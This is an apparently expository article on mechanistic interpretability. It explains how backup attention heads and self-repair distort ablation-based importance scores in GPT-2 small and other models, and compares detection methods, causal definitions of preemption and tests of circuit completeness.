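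The second test used eight models outside the GPT-2 family, ranging from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. In each model, Gong and colleagues ablated the four strongest induction heads together with ten more heads chosen by one of several scores. They measured the drop in the model's ability to continue repeated sequences and divided it by the drop when the ten extra heads were chosen at random.

| How the ten extra heads were chosen | Damage relative to random heads |
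|---|---|
| AtP\* in the intact model | 6.86 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 6.70 |
| Attribution patching in the intact model | 6.59 |
| Ablating each head alone | 4.20 |
| The next strongest induction heads | 3.75 |
| Co-activation | 2.63 |

The figures are averages over model families. Conditional co-ablation beat random selection in all eight models, but intact AtP\* did slightly better on average. Qwen2.5-7B raises the averages considerably because its ratio is about 22 for conditional co-ablation and both gradient methods. Without it, conditional co-ablation's average falls to 3.55.

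Intact scores probably do well here because many induction heads contribute at the same time, which makes them easier to detect than a backup that is silent in the intact model. Conditioning on a primary set should help most when the backups are nearly silent, and the IOI circuit is the only documented case of this so far.

A larger drop in accuracy also doesn't show that a method found better backups. On IOI, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and the eight heads that AtP\* ranked highest, and the model's accuracy fell to 18%. Removing the name movers and the eight documented backups left it at 71%. The AtP\* set probably did more damage because it contained heads that the task needs whether or not the name movers are present.

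### Do the IOI backups really take over from the name movers?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much ablating each of the eight backups lowered the logit difference, first with the name movers intact and then with all three ablated. They call the change between the two measurements the head's cross-interaction with the name movers. A positive value means that the head helps more, or harms less, once the name movers are ablated.

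| Head | Resembles a name mover | Effect with name movers present | Effect with name movers ablated | Cross-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Yes | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| 10.1 | Yes | +0.11 | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| 9.0 | Yes | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| 10.6 | Yes | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.10 |
| 9.7 | No | +0.34 | +0.36 | +0.03 |
| 11.9 | No | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.07 |
| 10.2 | No | +0.05 | +0.31 | +0.26 |
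| 11.2 | No | −0.36 | +0.24 | +0.60 |

Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers barely change. The largest increases are in heads 10.2 and 11.2, which together account for about 80% of the total increase across the eight backups. Head 10.2 copies both names equally, while 11.2 harms the task in the intact model but helps once the name movers are removed. Searching for backups by their resemblance to the name movers would therefore find mostly the wrong heads, at least by this measure.

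Some of the heads originally labeled as backups may be weaker name movers. Wang and colleagues required a head to have a noticeable direct effect after they removed the name movers, but didn't require that effect to be larger than before. A head that made the same modest contribution all along would therefore qualify, even though it didn't respond to the removal.

#### Is the ablation method responsible?

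The three unresponsive heads are hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.941. If conditional co-ablation had ranked those three at random and the other five perfectly, its AUC would have been about 0.81, so the method must have detected some change in at least one of those three heads.

The available evidence suggests that the replacement value isn't the main explanation, although Gong and colleagues used zero ablation and Vaidyanathan and colleagues used resample ablation. In an earlier version of their paper, Gong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.91 with zero ablation, 0.92 with mean ablation and 0.88 with resample ablation. Even the lowest is above 0.81, although the replacement prompts may have differed from those Vaidyanathan and colleagues used.

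The same earlier version lists the effects of zero-ablating some of the backups after removing the name movers. The effects were 0.14 for head 10.10, 0.38 for 10.6 and 0.42 for 10.2, compared with 0.10, 0.27 and 0.31 under resample ablation. These are fairly similar, given that the prompts also differ. But head 11.2, which has the largest cross-interaction, had an effect of −0.11 under zero ablation and +0.24 under resample ablation, so the experimental set-up matters for this head.

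The output measure is a more likely explanation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured only the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", while conditional co-ablation covers the whole vocabulary. Gong and colleagues found that less than 1% of each backup's measured effect lies in the direction that separates the two names. Head 10.10 ranked sixth in the earlier version of their list, even though its effect on the logit difference is about the same with and without the name movers. Presumably its effect on other tokens grows when the name movers are removed.

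This can't be the whole explanation, because the AtP\* comparison reached 0.938 and used only the logit difference. GradDrop reduces the influence of later compensation, whereas the cross-interactions are based on real ablations and include all of it. After the name movers are ablated, ablating 10.10 still leaves seven other backups, which may compensate for its loss as they did for the name movers'. Head 10.10 could then be doing more than before without its ablation effect growing.

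A researcher could test this by adding the strongest backups to the primary set and rescoring the remaining heads. Gong and colleagues note that the single-head ablations can be reused, which roughly halves the computation for each extra round. It would also be useful to zero-ablate the three unresponsive heads with and without the name movers and measure only the logit difference, which neither paper reports.

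### Positive interactions that don't come from backups

A positive cross-interaction isn't enough to show that two heads can replace each other. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 reduces the harm done by negative name mover 10.7, changing its effect from −1.25 to −0.62. The cross-interaction is +0.63, larger than that of any backup in the table, even though 10.7 hasn't taken over S-inhibition. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have positive cross-interactions.

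Ablating the name movers changes head 10.7's effect on the logit difference even more, from −1.25 to +0.27. Ranking heads by the growth of their signed effect would put this copy-suppression head far above every documented backup. Conditional co-ablation avoids this by comparing the sizes of effects, so a large harm that becomes a small benefit counts as shrinking. The same rule would penalise head 11.2, whose effect on the logit difference goes from −0.36 to +0.24. That head ranks highly only because the method also takes other tokens into account.

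Negative cross-interactions are easier to interpret. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads that supply their information. All 36 interactions were negative, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. The two heads in each pair are links in a chain, so ablating one reduces what the other contributes.

Interactions also appear between much larger groups. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but they push the model towards the wrong name when it is ablated, so removing them then raises the logit difference by 1.08. No score measured with the circuit intact would have predicted this change of sign.

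MLPs can also overlap. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer endings above 32. Mean-ablating MLP 1 lowered their measure of this preference by 0.374, and mean-ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. With resample ablation, the excess was similar, at 0.194. Earlier work had described the first few MLPs as mostly a chain, where each needs the output of those before it, but a chain should make the joint drop smaller than the sum.

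### Joint ablation in small sorting models

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) found a much larger gap between single and joint ablations in small transformers (four layers, four heads per layer) trained to sort numbers. Ye picked out the components that ranked much higher by gradient size than by ablation effect, mostly heads in the second layer. Ablating them one at a time reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while ablating them together reduced it by 43.8 points.

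Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times the damage expected from the individual results, but 14 is the joint loss divided by the average loss per component. It is fairer to compare the joint loss with the sum of the separate losses. Across ten models, Ye classified 35 heads in this way, or 3.5 per model. Counting only heads, the separate losses would add up to about 11 points, so the joint loss is roughly four times their sum. The joint loss ranged from 10 to 73 points.

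Even this gap needn't come from compensation, because Ye counted a sequence as correct only if every number was in the right place. Suppose the right number's logit is 1.0 higher than its closest rival's, and two heads each contribute 0.6 of that lead. Ablating either head leaves a lead of 0.4 and a correct answer, but ablating both puts the right number 0.2 behind and makes the answer wrong. Accuracy then shows a large interaction, even though the heads' contributions to the lead add up and neither head changes when the other is ablated. The IOI studies avoid this problem by measuring logits instead of accuracy. Ye's result is good evidence against pruning several heads because each looks expendable alone, but weaker evidence that the heads are backups for one another.

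### Shapley values: averaging over many removals

Another approach, the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, doesn't require choosing a primary set. It divides the credit for a joint result among the contributors. A head's Shapley value is the loss its ablation adds when all the heads are ablated one after another, averaged over all possible orders. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied this idea to individual neurons in *Neuron Shapley*.

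In terms of the interactions defined earlier, each interaction's credit is divided equally between the components involved:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{I(T)}{|T|}$$

For the OR gate, P and B each get a Shapley value of 0.5 and Z gets 0. This separates the backup from the irrelevant head, but doesn't show which of P and B is the backup. In the worked example, A gets 0.65, B gets 0.15 and N gets −0.20. These add up to the clean logit of 0.6, whereas the three single-ablation effects (0.3, 0 and −0.4) add up to −0.1.

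Averaging over ablation orders can dilute a backup's score. A head that matters only when all three name movers are ablated comes after all three in a quarter of the possible orders, so its score is a quarter of the loss it can prevent. Seven other backups would dilute its score further. Many orders also ablate a head after most of the model is gone, when its effect may have little to do with the undamaged model.

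Exact Shapley values require the loss for every subset of heads, which is infeasible for GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Gong and colleagues note that *Neuron Shapley* relies on sampling instead. Each sampled ordering of the heads would take 144 passes over the prompts, about half the computation of a complete conditional co-ablation, and a stable average requires many orderings.

### What the researcher has to know beforehand

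The methods differ most in what the researcher must supply. An output measure here is a task-specific quantity, such as the logit difference.

| Method | Needed beforehand | Passes for GPT-2 small, beyond the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating each head alone | Output measure | 144 |
| Ablating every pair of heads | Output measure | 10,440 |
| Shapley values | Output measure | 144 per sampled order |
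| Conditional co-ablation | Primary set | 283 |
| Change in direct contribution | Primary set and output measure | 1 |
| Co-activation | Primary set | 0 |
| Attention to the right name | What the primary heads attend to | 0 |

For IOI, removing the name movers once and comparing direct contributions needs the least compute of the ablation methods and gives an AUC of 0.971. But it can only find backups that write the answer directly, and it also picks out head 10.7, where the change is lifted erasure. Conditional co-ablation needs hundreds of passes but can also detect heads that affect the answer through other components.

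Most of these methods start with a primary set, and Gong and colleagues treat finding it as a separate problem. Single ablations can miss primary heads because of compensation, and direct contributions miss heads whose effects are mostly indirect. A poor primary set is also hard to notice, because the method still returns a ranked list. The wrong sets on IOI could be recognized only because Wang and colleagues had already labelled the backups, and a new circuit would not have those labels.

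## Which number is a component's true importance?

In the worked example, component A has three possible scores, depending on which later components the researcher freezes. Component N cancels 0.4 of A's output, and the backup, B, adds 0.3 when A is missing.

| Score for A | Question it answers | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | How much does A write towards the answer? | N and B |
| 0.6 | How much does A add on balance in the intact model? | B |
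| 0.3 | How much does the model lose without A? | Nothing |

These measurements are all valid, but a researcher shouldn't mix them. The 0.6 already includes N's cancellation, so also subtracting N's 0.4 would count the cancellation twice.

The scores can differ even more in real models. These estimates for the IOI task come from measurements by Gong and colleagues in GPT-2 small and by Gupta and colleagues in Pythia models, where they matched the heads' direct contribution at 0.5 logits.

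| Heads | Written | Added on balance | Lost without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers, GPT-2 small | 2.52 | about 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Retrieval heads, Pythia-410M | 0.50 | about 0.14 | −0.05 |
| Retrieval heads, Pythia-12B | 0.50 | about 0.45 | 0.38 |

The middle column is the least certain. For GPT-2 small, it is the loss from ablating the name movers with the eight documented backups frozen, which is too low if other heads also acted as backups. For the Pythia models, it is what the heads write minus the copy suppression that stops when they are ablated. This is too high if other components also erased the heads' output.

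### When is an ablation score an underestimate?

Whether an ablation score is an underestimate depends on what it is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure what the component adds to the intact model's output, it is too small only to the extent that later components replace the ablated component's contribution. Any part of the contribution that later components erase in the intact model never reaches the output, so the score should exclude it.

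By this standard, only about a third of the gap in Pythia-410M is an underestimate. The retrieval heads write 0.50 and their ablation effect is −0.05, so the gap is 0.55. About 0.36 of this is suppression that the clean model was already applying. The other 0.19 is the underestimate, and part of it comes from normalisation rather than backups.

Some evidence suggests that this suppression is part of how small models normally work. Gupta and colleagues estimated the logit difference after each layer of the undamaged Pythia models. In the four smaller models, it rose above its final value and then fell, while in the two largest it peaked at the output. They suggest that late suppression corrects an overshoot in the smaller models. In the four models they followed through training, the overshoot and the suppression broadly developed together, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.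 If the explanation is right, later layers in small models cancel part of what the retrieval heads write, so the heads' direct contribution overstates their role.

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a high direct effect and perfect repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. It could be either, because complete erasure and complete replacement both give an ablation score of zero in the two toy functions from McGrath and colleagues.

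### Backups and preemption

Philosophers of causation have a similar problem. Under a common test, one event caused another if the second wouldn't have happened without the first. Ablation applies this test to the parts of a model. Halpern (2015) discusses a well-known counterexample in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but it fails the test because the bottle would have broken without it.

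This is preemption, in which one cause produces an effect before a second cause can produce the same one. In simultaneous overdetermination, by contrast, both rocks hit the bottle together and either would have been enough. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. *Representation in large language models* (2025) warns more generally that a component may have played a role even if behaviour survives an intervention on it, because the behaviour may have had more than one sufficient cause.

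Mueller expects single ablations to find the component that normally acts and to miss only its backup. That is true if the backup replaces just part of the loss, but if it replaces all of it, ablating either component changes nothing and single ablations miss both. The name movers come close to complete replacement.

#### The argument and its premises

The case for calling A's score of 0.3 an underestimate goes like this:

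1. In the clean run, A contributes to the answer and B contributes nothing.
2. When A is missing, B contributes 0.3 because A is missing.
3. What a component contributed doesn't depend on what would have replaced it.
4. Therefore, ablating A costs 0.3 less than A contributed.

Real backups already contribute a little in the clean run. This weakens the first premise but not the conclusion, because only the increase in their contribution after the ablation hides part of the loss.

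Showing that B responds to A's absence requires an experiment for each suspected backup. The evidence for the IOI heads is mixed, and some documented backups barely change their effect on the answer when researchers remove the name movers. A head that would have made the same contribution anyway doesn't mask the importance of the removed head.

The third premise is philosophical, and the main reason to accept it is the bottle example, in which Billy's readiness to throw doesn't change what Suzy's rock did. Someone deciding whether the model can do without A may reject the premise as irrelevant, but they are then asking about the loss without A, and 0.3 is the correct answer to that question, not an underestimate.

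#### Freezing as a test of causation

*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes a natural way to handle preemption, which is to check whether the outcome would depend on the cause if the backup process were out of the picture. Halpern's definition does this by freezing. Suppose that $X$ had the value $x$ and the outcome $\varphi$ occurred. Then $X = x$ is a cause of $\varphi$ if there are some other variables $W$, with actual values $w$, and an alternative value $x'$ such that

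$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\;\neg\varphi$$

This means the outcome would not have occurred if $X$ had been $x'$ and the variables in $W$ had kept their actual values. (If $X$ stands for several variables, none of them may be superfluous.) In the bottle example, $W$ is whether Billy's rock hits, which it doesn't. With that held fixed, the bottle would survive if Suzy didn't throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the outcome doesn't depend on it whichever variables are held at their actual values.

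The same test works on the example if the outcome is a logit above 0.2. The clean logit is 0.6 and the logit without A is 0.3, so the outcome doesn't depend on A in the ordinary sense. With B frozen at zero, removing A lowers the logit to 0, so A is a cause. McGrath and colleagues suggested using Halpern's framework to decide whether the responsible component is the one that acts in the intact network or the one that compensates, and on this definition it is the one that acts.

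Freezing gives a stranger answer when the later component is an eraser. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there, and the victim survives. With the poison frozen in place, survival depends on the antidote, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival, even though there would have been no poison without the antidote.

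A and N have the same structure. N subtracts only because A writes, but freezing N keeps the subtraction in place after A is removed. The full freeze therefore counts overcoming N's subtraction as part of A's importance, even though A caused that subtraction, so it gives 1.0 instead of 0.6.

Halpern's solution is to disregard sufficiently abnormal situations, such as one where the assassin poisons the coffee without any antidote in it. This is a reason not to freeze N, but it doesn't fully justify freezing B, because a run with A missing and B silent also breaks the model's own rules. The case for freezing B has to be that we want to explain the clean run, in which B was silent.

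#### Amounts and thresholds

The definition also gives only a yes or no, while importance is a matter of degree. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kg to kill the fish, each company is a cause. If it takes 80 kg, only A is. If it takes 50 kg, neither is a cause alone, but the two together are. The companies dump the same amounts in each case, and the amounts add up, so the apparent redundancy comes from the threshold.

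Mueller argues that these puzzles about all-or-nothing causes still apply to neural networks, where effects are graded, because researchers reintroduce a threshold when they keep only components whose effect exceeds a cut-off. Mueller also notes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, because contributions to the same effect usually add up and each remains detectable. The nearest case since then may be attention self-repair, where softmax moves weight between two positions that hold the same information.

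### Was the opposition there all along?

Ahmad and colleagues object to the idea of a silent backup, arguing that an ablation only releases opposition already present in the clean model.

A single deletion can't settle this, because a switch and a gradual response can produce the same two readings, one before the ablation and one after. In their true-or-false experiment, Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal from the main verdict neurons in steps. Let $z$ be such a neuron's activation on a statement and $z'$ its activation on the partner statement, which has the opposite truth value. They set the neuron to

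$$z(\lambda) = \frac{z + z'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{z - z'}{2}$$

$\lambda$ is called the dose. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the signal that distinguishes true from false, and −1 inverts that signal.

A line, $E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$, was fitted to each later unit's contribution. The intercept $a$ is what the unit contributes when the signal is gone ($\lambda = 0$). A unit with a negative slope $\gamma$ is called a counterweight, and one with a positive slope, which passes the signal on, is called a relay.

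#### The evidence for a straight line

Of the 68 later units with reliable slopes, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The fitted lines also predicted the response at two doses left out of the fit.

The models' weights offer some independent support. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction a main neuron writes in matches the direction a later unit reads from. Units with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But the match doesn't predict whether a unit will oppose the signal or pass it on, and it correlates with the unit's clean contribution about as well as with the slope.

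They repeated the test on the IOI circuit, varying the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Ten of the circuit's heads lie in later layers, and seven of them followed the line, all as counterweights. Copy-suppression head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by backups 11.2 and 10.2, at −0.13 and −0.08. These are also the two backups whose effect grew most when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, so the same two stood out under two different methods.

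The other negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it was reacting to the name movers mainly through 10.7. When they controlled 10.7 together with the name movers, the response became nearly linear, and the $R^2$ of the fit rose from 0.41 to 0.97. Some of the irregularity in self-repair may therefore come from compensating components that respond to one another.

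#### What a negative slope leaves undecided

Lifted erasure and replacement both produce a negative slope. In the worked example, let $\lambda$ be the strength of A's output and suppose that B responds gradually:

| | Contribution at $\lambda = 1$ | Contribution at $\lambda = 0$ | Slope $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| B | 0 | +0.3 | −0.3 |

Both would count as counterweights. What separates them is the contribution at $\lambda = 0$: N stops subtracting, while B starts to add.

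Ahmad and colleagues highlight one counterweight in each model, and all four resemble N. When the signal is removed, they still oppose the verdict, but less than before, so "released opposition" describes them accurately. Gemma's counterweight, for example, contributes −0.33 on true statements and −0.10 on false ones at $\lambda = 0$, and supports the verdict only once the signal begins to invert.

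The IOI backups look more like B. Their direct contribution roughly triples when the name movers are removed, so they supply something that wasn't in the clean output. A linear response would mean that they respond in proportion to the name movers' signal, without a separate mechanism for when it is missing, but not that they had been cancelling what the name movers wrote.

The score of 0.3 need not be an underestimate if A's suppression of B by 0.3 counts as one of A's effects. A's net contribution would then be $1.0 - 0.4 - 0.3 = 0.3$, which equals the ablation score, and the other 0.3 of the clean logit would belong to B. The arithmetic is consistent, but it credits B with a contribution that B doesn't make in the clean run. This is like giving Billy part of the credit for the broken bottle because Suzy's throw stopped his from hitting it. Both ways of assigning credit describe the same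 responses, so the straight line can't be used to choose between them.

#### How far the evidence goes

Ahmad and colleagues tested only units with truth-related weights, so the ratio of counterweights to relays doesn't estimate how common each is in a model. The four large models performed one task, and the IOI test adds only ten heads in one small model. The result for those heads also depends partly on the choice of reference run, since all ten follow the line with a different one.

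The response is also not exactly straight. At the doses held out from the fit, interpolating between neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the line's error, and a quadratic curve about a sixth. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the test shows a smooth response that a line approximates well, but does not establish that a line is the best description.

Averaging over statement pairs could hide abrupt switching too, because a unit that switched on at a different dose for each pair would still show a gradual rise in its average response. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that is unresponsive to the signal in the clean model and activates only after an ablation.

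Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear mechanism, because it varies so much between heads and between tokens. Their conclusion still holds for ordinary ablations, where part of the repair comes from normalisation and not from any opposing component. But some of their results fit a gradual response. They added a head's output to the residual stream that the same head reads, then ran the model again. Some heads then contributed less, and for one head in GPT-2 Medium the reduction was proportional to the amount added. If later heads with the same function respond this way, they will contribute more when an earlier head's output is missing, without any mechanism for detecting the ablation.

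### How the replacement value changes the score

Any replacement for a neuron's activation corresponds to some dose. Writing $m$ for the midpoint between $z$ and $z'$, a replacement value $v$ gives

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(v - m)}{z - z'}$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. The midpoint is 4, and the dose on the true statement is $v - 4$.

| Replacement on the true statement | Value | Dose |
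|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | +1 |
| Average over a balanced set of statements | 4 | 0 |
| Resampled from a false statement | 3 | −1 |
| Resampled from another true statement | 5 | +1 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 |

Zero ablation pushes the neuron far beyond a full inversion here, even though it sounds like removing the signal. Resampling either leaves the signal unchanged or inverts it, depending on which prompt is drawn. Mean ablation removes the signal for this pair, but it can be far off when the two activations are close together. If they were 4.2 and 4.1, replacing the first with 4 would give a dose of −3. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude.

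An ablation study therefore mixes different doses, and later components compensate by a different amount at each dose. The same ablation method can also give two heads quite different doses. On the IOI task, mean-ablating name mover 9.9 gave a dose outside the range from −1 to +1 for 8% of prompt pairs, compared with 40% for 9.6.

The response is linear only within that range, which covers the neurons' natural activations, and levels off beyond it. Four of the ten later IOI heads had stopped responding linearly by a dose of −3, and eight had stopped before −7. This gives some support to Rushing and Nanda's warning about activations that no input would produce. Compensation measured at a dose of −4 may be a poor guide to how the components respond to one another on real text.

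### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose choosing the replacement that does the least damage. They define a component's importance by the best performance that the model could have achieved without it. If $f(x, r)$ is the model's output on input $x$ with the component's output set to $r$, and $f(x)$ is its normal output, optimal ablation uses the constant

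$$r^* = \arg\min_r\; \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x, r),\, f(x)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. There is no formula for $r^*$, so they start from the component's average output and improve it by gradient descent.

Their reason is that an ablation can do two kinds of damage: deletion, which removes information about the input that later components need, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Spoofing may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or leave its activations inconsistent with one another. Only deletion reflects what the component contributed, so they look for the replacement that causes the least spoofing.

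No ablation whose replacement is independent of the input can give a lower loss than the best constant. Each constant $r$ has some expected loss, and replacing the component's output with random draws gives an average of those losses, which can't be below the smallest. This covers zero, mean and ordinary resample ablation, but not replacements that depend on the prompt, such as the component's output on the same sentence with different names.

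The choice of ablation method makes a large difference on the IOI task. For the median head or MLP, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Li and Janson infer that spoofing accounts for most of what the older methods measure. Optimal ablation's ranking of components was also the closest to the ranking from the ablation that changes only the names, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

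A component can score low under optimal ablation even if the model depends heavily on it. For example, a component that writes the same vector on every prompt carries no information about the input, and it scores zero because the best constant to replace its output with is that vector.

Optimal ablation doesn't correct for self-repair either. Later components can still respond to the ablation, and the search for $r^*$ favours values that prompt a backup to restore the answer. The score estimates the least the model could lose without the component, so it measures the same kind of quantity as the 0.3 in the worked example. For a component with a good backup, it can be close to zero even if the component supplied the whole answer in the clean run.

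## What do the corrections mean for claims that a circuit is complete?

Researchers mostly use component scores to decide which components belong in a circuit. If they also call the circuit complete, they are claiming that nothing important lies outside it. Self-repair makes this hard to check, because a head that does nothing in the clean run can become essential once researchers remove other heads.

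### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues run a circuit on its own by mean-ablating everything outside it. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when only $C$ is running. $C \setminus K$ is the circuit with a set of heads $K$ knocked out. They define three criteria:

- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, so the circuit alone does about as well as the model.
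- Completeness: $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit, so the circuit and the model still behave alike after the same damage.
- Minimality: for every head $v$ in the circuit, there is some set $K$ of the circuit's other heads for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large, so $v$ matters in at least one situation.

When $K$ is empty, the completeness score is the faithfulness gap, so a complete circuit must also be faithful. But a faithful circuit can be incomplete. In the earlier example, A adds 1.0 to the logit, N cancels 0.4 of it, and B adds 0.3 only when A is missing. A circuit of A and N gives 0.6, the same as the full model. But if a researcher knocks out A, the circuit gives 0 and the model gives 0.3, because the model still has B.

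Adding B makes the circuit complete. Removing B changes nothing while A is intact, so B passes the minimality test only because the test allows other heads to be removed first.

A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still leave out the head that produced the answer in the clean run. Suppose two heads form an OR gate, where either is enough to produce the answer. Head P normally produces it, and head B takes over completely when P is missing. A circuit containing only P is perfectly faithful. So is a circuit containing only B, because running it alone means ablating P, which switches B on.

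#### How the IOI circuit does

The 26-head IOI circuit has a faithfulness gap of 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues compared it with a naive circuit that leaves out the backup name movers, the negative name movers and some of the other heads. The naive circuit's gap is 0.1, so it is the better circuit when judged by faithfulness alone.

The naive circuit does worse on completeness than the 26-head circuit. When random subsets or whole classes of heads were knocked out of both the model and the naive circuit, the model often performed much better than what was left of the circuit. The 26-head circuit passed both of these checks.

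But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. To look for harder cases, Wang and colleagues built up $K$ one node at a time, choosing nodes to make the gap as large as possible. This search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The naive circuit did about as badly on the same search. Most of the sets mixed heads from several classes. Wang and colleagues left the reason for the gaps to future work.

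The best-known circuit in a language model passes the easier completeness checks but fails the hardest one. It passes the minimality test, although some heads pass only narrowly, with an effect of about 1% of the logit difference.

### Removing the whole circuit is a weaker test

Since nobody can try every subset, several later papers remove the whole circuit and check whether the model can still do the task. If performance collapses, they call the circuit complete. This test covers only the case where $K$ is the whole circuit, and it measures the damaged model's performance without comparing it with a damaged circuit's.

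The table applies these tests to a gate with two inputs, where the full model's output is 1.

| Gate | Circuit contains | Output of circuit alone | Output after removing circuit | Largest gap in Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | One input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | One input | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR or AND | Both inputs | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the circuit exposes the missing OR input, because the model still works without the circuit. It doesn't expose the missing AND input, because removing the other input is enough to break the gate. A circuit can therefore pass the removal test with half of a mechanism missing. The faithfulness test would catch that error, so running both tests is more useful than running either alone.

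### Combining noising and denoising

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use these gates to explain why standard search methods produce incomplete circuits. They analyze connections between components and add a third gate, ADDER, whose inputs make separate contributions that sum. They then work out which inputs noising and denoising can find, and which a circuit needs.

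| Gate | Found by noising | Found by denoising | Needed for faithfulness | Needed to pass the removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | All | One or none | All | One |
| OR | One or none | All | One | All |
| ADDER | All | All | All | All |

Most search methods use noising, so OR gates are where they go wrong. How they go wrong depends on the algorithm:

- ACDC works back from the output and deletes each connection whose removal makes little difference. It deletes the first OR input it tries and then has to keep the last one, so the search order decides which input survives.
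- EdgePruning learns which connections to keep by gradient descent. One OR input is enough for faithfulness, and the pressure for a small circuit removes the rest. The survivor depends on the starting values.
- EAP, which applies attribution patching to connections, scores each one while all the others are intact. Every OR input then looks unimportant, and EAP misses them all.

Chen and colleagues propose running noising and denoising together. For ACDC and EAP, they add the two effects. For EdgePruning, they learn a separate mask for each and average the masks. Comparing the two searches also helps classify connections. A connection found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER gate. The two circuits must be about the same size, because otherwise many ADDER connections end up in the wrong group.

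#### Results in GPT-2 small

They tested the combined method with all three algorithms on three tasks: IOI, predicting a later year, and matching a pronoun to its subject (as in "Many girls insulted themselves"). The circuits had between 100 and 5,000 connections. Removing a circuit found by the combined method hurt the model more than removing one of the same size found by noising. The difference was largest for EAP, as the analysis predicts.

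The combined method also gave more stable circuits. For each method, stability was measured by generating 30 circuits with different random seeds and counting the connections on which each pair disagreed. The table shows how many more disagreements noising alone produced than the combined method on IOI.

| Connections in circuit | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
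| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

EAP has the smallest differences, which fits the explanation that instability comes from choosing arbitrarily between OR inputs, since EAP doesn't pick any. The EdgePruning result is harder to interpret because averaging two masks would probably make the circuit more stable even if the model had no OR gates. Chen and colleagues point out that the differences grow with circuit size, but as a share of the circuit they hardly change, staying at 8% to 10% for EdgePruning.

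With ACDC and EdgePruning, noising and the combined method produced about equally faithful circuits, while denoising alone produced less faithful ones. With EAP, the combined method was clearly more faithful than noising, because a circuit with no OR inputs can't do the task in the normal way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that similar faithfulness makes it hard to show that their circuits are better in practice, and describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

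#### Are these OR gates the same as backups?

In the IOI circuit that the combined method found with ACDC, OR gates usually joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates usually joined heads with different roles. But the method classified the three name movers' connections to the output as an ADDER gate, even though name movers are the standard example of heads with backups.

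The likely reason is that cutting a connection affects only one receiver, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains. If a researcher cuts only the connection from a name mover to the output, later heads still read what the name mover wrote, so they do not compensate. In the worked example, cutting A's connection to the output lowers the logit by the full 1.0, the same drop as ablating A with N and B frozen. Searching over connections therefore makes heads like A easier to find.

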